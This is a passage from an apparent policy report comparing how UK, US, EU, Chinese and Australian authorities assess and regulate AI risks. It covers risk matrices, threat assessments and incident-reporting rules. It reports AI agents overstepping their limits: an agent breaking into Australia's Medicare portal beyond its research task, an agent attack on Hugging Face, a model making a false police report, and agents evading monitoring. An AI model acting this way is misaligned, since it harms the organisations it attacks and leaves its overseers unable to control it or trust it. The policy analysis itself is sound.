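The guide divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, is a discrete, time-limited event that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk wears down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide's examples are climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and the evolving impact of AI.

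Since July 2025, the UK government has covered chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which groups 26 of them under seven themes. Officials use a different method to assess these risks, so readers cannot check whether the long-term effects of AI score higher or lower than a cyberattack on a data centre.

The division makes sense for emergency planners because a fire service can rehearse for a flood but not for twenty years of declining trust in what people see online. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* explains that chronic risks can also make acute ones more likely and more serious. The officials responsible for each acute risk now have to show how chronic risks such as AI affect that risk.

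AI-assisted cyberattacks can therefore be scored both as acute events and as a chronic influence on such events. A fake sexual image of a schoolgirl qualifies as neither unless it leads to a national emergency. Hundreds of British children reported suspected fakes of themselves in the first half of 2026. Each report was urgent for the child and the police, but none was a national event on its own.

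### Threat assessments from intelligence agencies

A threat assessment starts from adversaries and what they are likely to do, whereas a risk register starts from an event and its consequences. The UK's main public threat assessment for AI is the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It rates likelihood but doesn't score impact. Its likelihood ratings are set phrases from a scale that British intelligence analysts share, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "likely" 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%.

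The NCSC judged advanced attacks that are fully automated from start to finish "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to stay involved. Since then, one framework has turned security updates into attacks on known flaws without human involvement, and GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a well-protected simulated network by itself. Neither was an advanced attack on a defended organisation in the real world, so the forecast hasn't clearly failed. "Unlikely" could also mean about a one-in-three chance, which is too high for a power company to ignore. The assessment looks weaker on novices. The NCSC expected AI to help them, from a low base, with opportunistic information gathering and disruption, but the FBI now warns that people with minimal expertise can use ARTEX to attack several organisations at once.

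The agency's newer judgements extend to 2028. In June it considered it likely that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In November it considered it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware against power stations, airports and hospitals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. These forecasts don't cover how many attacks will succeed or how much damage they will do, so they can't be placed on the risk matrix.

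The 2025 assessment covers directed misuse at length and mentions prompt injection as a way into company systems. It does not discuss agents that exceed their instructions, and it explicitly excludes influence operations. After the July incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the unsanctioned actions "a serious reminder" of the risks and asked for real-time oversight, but he gave no probability that such actions would recur.

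The US intelligence agencies publish a much broader document each year. The *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), released in March 2026 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out their joint view of threats to the country. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, told a Senate committee that the assessment followed the order of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) records her remarks, in which a separate passage on AI came after migration, drug trafficking, terrorism, missiles, cyberattacks and Russian activity in the Arctic. That order reflects the White House's priorities rather than a calculation of how much damage each threat would do.

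Gabbard said AI would probably accelerate cyber threats, citing an August 2025 extortion operation in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions. She also said humans had to stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This comes close to describing unsanctioned action by AI, but she did not say how likely it was.

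AI is a major theme of the full US intelligence assessment, but the assessment omits AI's use in disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies may have judged this threat to be small, or their priorities may not have included it. A scoring method would at least have required them to record a low score, which outsiders could then have challenged.

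### Lists of risks for AI developers

The European Union leaves the scoring to the companies that build the models. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four systemic risks that developers have to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
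- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, when a model makes large and sophisticated attacks possible or easier
- harmful manipulation, when a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The code doesn't rank the four risks. For each one, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm from its own model and compares the result with limits it set in advance. Directed misuse fits under cyber offence, and serious unsanctioned actions fit under loss of control. Hijacked agents don't fit neatly into any of the four, because the model is the victim's own tool. Large-scale persuasion is the only content-related harm on the list. Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to health and fundamental rights, but how much attention fake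 sexual images get depends more on the developer.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, separates flaws in the technology itself, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society and ethics. Its main concerns include false and harmful content, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework suggests five grades of risk, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. Each grade therefore applies to a particular use of AI. A chatbot with 100 million users could get a high grade for its reach, even if the risk to each user is small.

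The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest shared account of the science. More than 30 countries support the report, now in its second edition, which found growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. It reviews research on both groups of harm but does not rank them or recommend policies. That probably makes it easier for countries with very different politics to support it.

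| Document | Purpose | Method | Treatment of agents | Treatment of content-related harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register 2026 | Preparing for emergencies | Likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst case | No new entry; AI makes cyberattacks easier | Disinformation, as part of democratic interference |
| NCSC assessment to 2027 | Warning of cyber threats | Probability phrases, no impact score | Misuse and prompt injection | Influence operations left out |
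| US Annual Threat Assessment 2026 | Informing the President and Congress | Expert judgement, in the order of White House priorities | AI speeds up attacks; humans must keep control | Disinformation skipped |
| EU code of practice | Showing compliance with the AI Act | Each developer assesses its own models | Cyber offence and loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| China's framework 2.0 | Guiding developers and users | Five grades, by use, capability and reach | Cyberattacks and loss of control | False and harmful content |
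| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Summarising the science | Review of research, no ranking | Covered | Covered |

The UK government has also tried a method that doesn't use scores. It wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 so that departments can test their policies against them, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. If a department learned that its fraud policy would fail in three of the five, it could use that to improve the policy, but the Treasury still wouldn't know whether to spend the next £10 million on fraud or on cyber defence.

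### Two harms with the same expected loss

Suppose that scams with cloned voices cost 100,000 people one unit each every year. A unit could be £1,000. Suppose also that an attack by AI agents on the power grid has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost 10 million units. The expected yearly losses are the same:

scams: 100,000 × 1 = 100,000 units

grid attack: 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 units

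The scams and the grid attack end up far apart on the matrix. The scams are certain to happen, so their likelihood score is 5. The grid attack has about a 2% chance of happening in two years, so its score is 3. For impact, this example assumes that "moderate" runs from 100,000 to 1 million units and "catastrophic" starts at 10 million. If officials count a whole year of scams as one event, its impact is moderate, and the grid attack is two rows higher and two columns away. If they count each scam as a separate event, its impact is minor and the gap grows to four rows, even though the victims' total losses are the same.

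In practice the scams would probably not be on the matrix, because they have no starting date and require no sudden emergency response, so they aren't an acute risk. A minister who read only the register would see the grid attack in the top row but nothing about the scams, which have the same average cost.

Relying on past records would produce the opposite mistake. After ten years, the scams would have cost a million units, but there would be about a 90% chance that the grid attack had never happened. A count of police complaints would then probably show thousands of scam victims and no grid attack. One good reason governments keep registers is to avoid this mistake.

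The focus on single events also understates the harm from ordinary cyberattacks. These cost British organisations almost $20 billion (about £15 billion) a year, according to an NCSC estimate reported in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The register's scenario of an attack on a water company would cost hundreds of millions. If agents raised the total cost of everyday attacks by just 10%, no entry on the matrix would have to move, even though the extra £1.5 billion a year would exceed the financial cost of the water company scenario. This comparison leaves out the deaths that scenario could cause.

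### Other faults of risk matrices

Each square covers a wide range of likelihoods and costs. A risk with a 6% chance of costing £100 million could fall in the same square as one with a 24% chance of costing £900 million, because both have a likelihood score of 4 and a cost in the hundreds of millions. But their expected losses are £6 million and £216 million, a 36-fold difference.

Scoring likelihood in bands can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 4.9% chance of losing £900 million is an expected loss of about £44 million, and a 5.1% chance of losing £100 million is an expected loss of about £5 million, but the second risk gets the higher likelihood score because it falls in a higher band. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that when rarer risks tend to be more severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random choices.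 National registers contain many rare, severe risks.

The UK's two time periods also distort comparisons between risks. Suppose a flood and a cyberattack each have a 1.5% chance of happening in any year. The flood scores 4 because its chance over five years is 7.3%, while the cyberattack scores 3 because its chance over two years is 3.0%. A reader comparing the scores would wrongly conclude that the flood is more likely.

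For AI, the matrix's most serious fault may be that it can stay the same while the total danger grows. Suppose ten independent cyber risks each have a 6% chance of happening within two years, and AI doubles each chance to 12%. All ten stay in the 5% to 25% band, but the chance that at least one happens rises from 46% to 72%. The guide treats AI mainly as something that makes existing risks worse, and the matrix is poor at showing this kind of change.

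Giving a risk a single position on the matrix also hides how unsure officials are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the likelihood of a widespread digital outage ranges from 1% to above 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover nine of the 25 squares, but the guide's matrix shows digital resilience failure in only one.

The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction of future events. Many emergencies have the same consequences, such as lost power or crowded hospitals, so a plan for those consequences is useful even if the scores are wrong. This justifies using the register to write emergency plans, but not using a risk's position in it, or absence from it, to decide how much money the risk deserves.

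### What secret evidence does to outside checking

The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. It may know of attacks that no company has disclosed, so public evidence could make agents look less dangerous than they are. But outside researchers can't tell whether a judgement such as "highly likely" comes from intercepted plans or from published news reports.

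According to the guide, the government also leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public register or doesn't list them individually. The lack of an entry for loss of control therefore doesn't prove that officials haven't scored it. They may have scored it in the classified assessment, decided that it wasn't a plausible emergency, or not got to it yet, and each would call for a different response from Parliament.

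Outsiders can still check forecasts after the fact. If the NCSC calls 20 separate developments "unlikely", about five to seven of them should happen. The agency has been too alarmed if none do, and too relaxed if 12 do. This check takes years and needs forecasts precise enough to mark right or wrong. A forecast about "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" is hard to mark because two experts could disagree about whether an attack was advanced.

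Evidence on content-related harms is mostly more open than warnings based on secret intelligence, which only the issuing agency can revise. Researchers can take their own sample of public images and dispute a charity's count, as several did with the Grok images, and their criticism can move estimates of fake images up or down.

### No direct comparison

No government is known to have published an assessment that rates harms from AI agents and harms from AI-generated content on the same scale. The UK register comes closest, despite its gaps. The FBI's complaint figures cover both kinds of harm, but they record reported losses and don't estimate what could happen.

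The official documents can't simply be combined, because they assess different things and a "high" rating in one has no equivalent in the others.

A usable comparison would need the loss from each kind of harm in an ordinary year and in a very bad one, measured in the same units over the same period. Money alone wouldn't be enough, since there is no agreed way to weigh a child's humiliation against a hospital's lost working hours, but a government could publish the number of people seriously harmed alongside the cost. The comparison would also have to count unsanctioned actions by AI agents. The UK has already committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents, but it has not published a likelihood or an impact for the events the unit is supposed to handle.

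## What governments have told their agencies and companies to do

Governments that haven't rated the risks of AI agents against those of AI-generated content have still had to decide what their agencies work on, how much to spend and what to require of companies. These decisions are evidence of their priorities, but an agency's mandate, budget and legal powers can each suggest different priorities. In the UK, for example, the institute with the most expertise on agents has almost no legal powers.

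### The UK's renamed institute

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

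This mandate covers some harmful content as well as attacks on networks. Fake images of child abuse and cloned voices stayed in the institute's remit because offenders use them to commit crimes. A hiring model that marks down one group of applicants fell outside it, although discrimination in hiring is unlawful too. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. One of its jobs was to find ways to stop people making child sexual abuse images with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

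Kyle played down how much was changing. His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), described the listed risks as priorities the staff had "always focussed on", and Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's later publications are better evidence of whether it did. Most of those on agents concern cyberattacks, hijacking and loss of control, but the institute also helped run the 2026 experiments on political persuasion, a content-related harm that Kyle hadn't listed. Both of his documents mentioned possible harm from "the models themselves", 17 months before the institute's own test agents acted outside the limits set for them.

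On bias, Kyle pointed to two programmes in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the AI assurance work helps organisations check that a system does what its supplier claims. Neither programme has the power to order companies to act. The government leaves that to regulators, mainly the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, for illegal and harmful material online. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates the regulators, which leaves some victims without redress. The committee credited the government with important steps to reduce risks, "especially around national security".

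Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing to deal with illegal content. It opened an investigation into X over the Grok images in January 2026. It said at the time that it couldn't investigate the creation of images in the separate Grok app, because the Act covers only some chatbots. Parliament had written the Act mainly for services on which people share material with one another. The government promised in February to close the gap.

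Spending figures also depend on which bodies are counted. In 2023 the government gave the AI Security Institute's predecessor £100 million, but offered only up to £400,000 for work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The National Audit Office reported the same year that Ofcom expected to spend £169 million on preparing and introducing online safety regulation by March 2025. Most of the material Ofcom regulates has nothing to do with AI, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but counting only the institute's funding would underestimate what the UK spends on harmful content.

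The institute relies on developers' consent to test their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in UK law, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous model. A developer that refused to cooperate with the institute would lose some goodwill, whereas Ofcom can fine a platform that ignores it up to a tenth of its revenue.

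### American agencies and voluntary promises

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to arrange voluntary tests with developers and concentrate on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST, CAISI's parent body, delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

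Kyle had left bias to other officials. The Action Plan went further, since a company that relied on the revised guide would have less reason to look for bias or misinformation at all. The plan still addressed some generated content, recommending standards for deepfakes that people submit as evidence in court.

In February 2026, CAISI began its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led technical standards, open protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and research into agents' security and identity. An identity standard could help a bank's system confirm which agent is requesting a payment and on whose authority. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them.

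The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 treats AI as an aid to existing attackers that speeds up intrusions and helps less skilled people. The bureau plans to share warnings automatically, within minutes if possible, and to put a specialist in industrial control systems in each of its 56 field offices. Its priority is to arrest and prosecute attackers or, if it can't reach them, to seize their money and take down their servers. This approach suits cases where someone directs an AI to attack, but if an agent breaks into a network without anyone asking it to, there may be no attacker to arrest. The strategy also covers some of the damage from deceptive content, since an FBI team works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers and returns hundreds of millions of dollars to victims each year.

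CISA published its own strategy on 26 October. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the agency promises a more "aggressive, anticipatory" defence of critical infrastructure, including modernised industrial equipment and emergency communications that keep working during an attack. CISA gave itself 180 days to explain how it will carry out the strategy and measure the results. Like the FBI's document, the strategy mostly commits the agency itself to act and places few obligations on AI developers.

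The White House has relied on voluntary commitments from developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). The companies agreed to have internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by the board. The safeguards are meant to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or gain access they shouldn't have. The accord therefore addresses unsanctioned actions quite directly, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

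Trump then created an interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, a senior defence official, the head of the government's personnel office, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. At its first meeting in October, the task force chose to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Content-related harms aren't on that list, though the group plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

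CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump ranks staying ahead of China and preserving AI's economic gains above the public's worries about the technology. US agencies' focus on security shows that the administration takes security risks most seriously, but it has been no more willing to regulate them than other AI risks.

Federal law is firmer on fake sexual images than on AI agents. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and the FTC can take action against platforms that don't. Someone who makes a fake but doesn't publish it or threaten to doesn't break this law.

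States have gone furthest in regulating the developers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

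### What the EU and China enforce

The EU's AI Act applies to both groups of harm, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and restrict a model's sale. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

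These powers may not apply to an incident like the one in July. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's voluntary code also covers a model's development, so developers who sign it accept wider duties. The UK committee identified the same weakness in British law and listed controls on training and internal use among its ten gaps.

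Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban applies to AI systems, while the American takedown rule applies only after an image has appeared online and someone has asked for its removal. The EU ban will be hard to enforce against open-weight image generators, because there may be no company in Europe to fine.

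China has the longest list of content rules. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Those whose services could influence public opinion have also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An official standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, nearly all of which concern what the model produces. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material with a visible mark and another in the file's metadata.

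China's rules for human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 required a person to take over when a user spoke explicitly about suicide, and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These measures address the same harm as American lawsuits over chatbots, but they apply to the whole industry, whereas a court decides who was at fault in one case. China's other content rules are harder to compare with Western laws because they protect the government from criticism as well as people from fraud and humiliation. The extent of those rules therefore doesn't show how much weight China gives to victims.

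China's security rules are also binding. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. They must do so whether a person or an AI agent caused the incident.

| | What binds companies on agents | What binds them on content | Who enforces it | Published money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | General law on hacking and data protection; no duty to give access to models | Online Safety Act; criminal law on intimate images | Ofcom, the data regulator, police | £100 million for the institute's predecessor (2023); £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit; £169 million for Ofcom's online safety work to March 2025 |
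| US | General law on hacking and consumer protection; California's frontier law, New York's from January 2027 | Take It Down Act; state consumer law | FTC, Justice Department, state attorneys general | Up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor (2024) |
| EU | AI Act's rules for the most capable models | AI Act's ban on intimate imagery; Digital Services Act for platforms | AI Office and national authorities | More than 125 staff in the AI Office (2025) |
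| China | Cybersecurity law and incident reporting | Output rules, labels, rules for human-like services | Cyberspace Administration, police | None known for AI alone |

The money column is only a rough guide, because the figures cover different years and some include work unrelated to AI. The legal columns are more informative. The UK and the US federal government have specific laws on harmful content, while agents mostly fall under general laws written with human hackers in mind. Yet official speeches in both countries suggest that agents are a higher priority than harmful content.

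One explanation is that illegal images are easier to define. Lawmakers can describe a sexual image of a real person who didn't consent, and a platform can delete it. A rule that separates an agent's useful initiative from an unauthorized action would be much harder to write. Fake images also had many visible victims by 2025, when few people outside the industry had heard of an agent acting without authorization.

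### Whether a developer has to report an incident

Australia's response to an agent breach shows why so many officials made reporting their first demand. In July 2026 the country's AI safety priorities still included consumer law and automated decisions by federal agencies, according to the Attorney-General's Department. On 24 July, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face attack, it didn't know that another OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, five weeks earlier.

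Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents the government released on 23 November. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

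OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where no one read the message for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend, confirmed it on 15 September and rated the impact low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach.

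If a law had required OpenAI to report the breach within five days of noticing it, the government would have learned about it up to 24 days sooner. Only better monitoring would have shortened the largest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because nobody can report an incident they haven't detected. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay, which it could cut by giving companies a single place to report incidents.

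Existing duties differ in what triggers them:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | What has to be reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Serious incidents involving their models |
| California | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Critical safety incidents, narrowly defined |
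| New York, from January 2027 | The same kind of developer | 72 hours | Safety incidents |
| China | The operator of the affected network | Usually 1 to 4 hours | Serious cyber incidents |

The EU's code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or rights. These deadlines probably reflect how quickly outsiders need to respond, not a judgement that a power cut is worse than a death. But developers must tell the authorities about an agent's attack on a power company sooner than about a chatbot that drove a user to self-harm.

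The Medicare breach might not have counted under California's law, where a loss of control has to cause death or injury. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify as a catastrophic risk, but only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also trigger a report, but only if the deception shows a much greater risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke it. The Chinese rule is weak in a case like this for a different reason, because it relies on the network's operator, and Medicare's operator didn't know that anything had happened.

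OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised and said the company would now tell affected parties immediately. It was also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would accept a legal duty to report, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Kwon argued that society's representatives should set the standard so that companies don't have to invent one during a crisis.

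On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) links them to global unease about the hacking incidents. A new regulator would be able to penalise AI companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its agencies. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm their models caused. This offence would suit cases where an AI agent took actions nobody sanctioned, because prosecutors wouldn't have to find a person who intended the break-in.

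A parliamentary inquiry has since published 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes two that affect reporting. The first would place independent evaluators inside AI laboratories with access like an employee's, so the authorities would depend less on what companies choose to disclose. The second would stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to penalise the company that made them, though they could still investigate independently and penalise it based on other evidence. This protection should encourage companies to report early, but a regulator may struggle to build a separate case when the company holds almost all the records.

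None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The police have opened no criminal investigation into OpenAI. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would carry out the independent checks, started with a commitment of A$29.9 million, according to Region (2025). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the qualified testers will come from.

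The US position is less clear. LBC reported that in October the US had no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, although members of Congress had introduced a bill. At its first meeting, the task force agreed to develop "protocols and mechanisms" for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, but did not discuss new laws. TRT Haber, a Turkish broadcaster, gave a stronger account in *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, reporting that the task force told companies on 10 October to report runaway agents at once or face the consequences. The reported instruction followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police. TRT Haber calls the instruction binding but cites no law that makes it so.

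Two days later, the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, discussed third-party audits that the government could check for itself. He also pointed to existing product-liability law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If Congress passes no new law, consequences for US companies will have to come from regulators and courts applying older ones.

### The FTC's investigation and California's lawsuit

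The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The incident therefore didn't cause the investigation, though it has probably shaped it. The agency hasn't said whether it has found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

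The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* outlines how each part could apply to agents. A developer might act unfairly if it released or poorly contained an agent that could foreseeably carry out cyberattacks, and deceptively if it exaggerated its safeguards. Deception looks easier to prove, because investigators can compare a company's public promises with its internal records. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by wider benefits, but the known victims of the July attack were mainly technology companies.

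The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that companies should be liable for harm their AI products do, and he objects to treating the products like people. He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His comparison works well for an attacker who directs an agent, but less well for the Hugging Face attack, because nobody told the agents to break in. A court would have to look at what OpenAI did beforehand, including how it built the test and who was monitoring it.

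California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law. He argues that the Hugging Face attack "was entirely foreseeable", according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. He also claims that the company is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the public at large. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct.

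NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than it had disclosed publicly. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control or how many tests it ran. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety, obstructing his investigation and discouraging staff from raising concerns.

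OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have had similar incidents, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care. NPR reports that the company had already admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Bonta's case is also harder to make because the most serious dangers in his complaint, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, haven't happened. The case is at an early stage, and his claims remain allegations.

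State officials had acted against harmful content well before this. In August 2025 Bonta and 44 other attorneys general warned 12 AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. By the time he sued over agents, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had harmed children, given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

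## Whether national security should come first

When the UK government took bias out of its AI institute's remit in February 2025, a spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told UKTN, a technology news site, that "the first job of any government is keeping its citizens safe." Critics of the change did not dispute that, but they disagreed about which dangers count and whether security has to come at the expense of other work. Some arguments for putting security first are much better than others.

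### Severe and irreversible events

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs part of a letter from AISI. The institute believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also said that whoever had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, had probably used AI tools. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

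Those who want such warnings to take priority argue that a bad enough event deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on judging risks in public debate, summarizes this idea. The essay responds to critics such as the editors of *Nature*, who wanted people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm.

A government may also have reason to give a disaster more weight than its expected loss alone would justify. If one hospital loses power, others can take its patients, but not if they all lose power at once. In the earlier example, voice-cloning scams and a 1% yearly chance of an attack on the power grid had the same expected loss. If ministers give losses from the grid attack double weight, the grid comes first. But if the true chance is 0.25%, the scams come first even with the double weight. No one has a record of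 such attacks that would show whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.25%.

Critics can also argue that severity depends on whether it is measured by event or by victim. Victims often can't undo the spread of a fake sexual image or recover stolen savings, so if irreversible harm deserves extra weight, some content-related harms deserve it too. The damage known so far from the DWP attack is easier to reverse. Officials took services offline as a precaution, payments continued, and the government had found no evidence that the attackers took personal data. The severity argument is a good reason to prepare for attacks on shared infrastructure, but not to prioritize every cyberattack over every fake image.

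### Work that only a government can do

Kyle also cited the institute's access to the rest of the security state as a reason for its focus. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the "national security community". Charities and outside researchers can't read classified reports on a power station's weaknesses.

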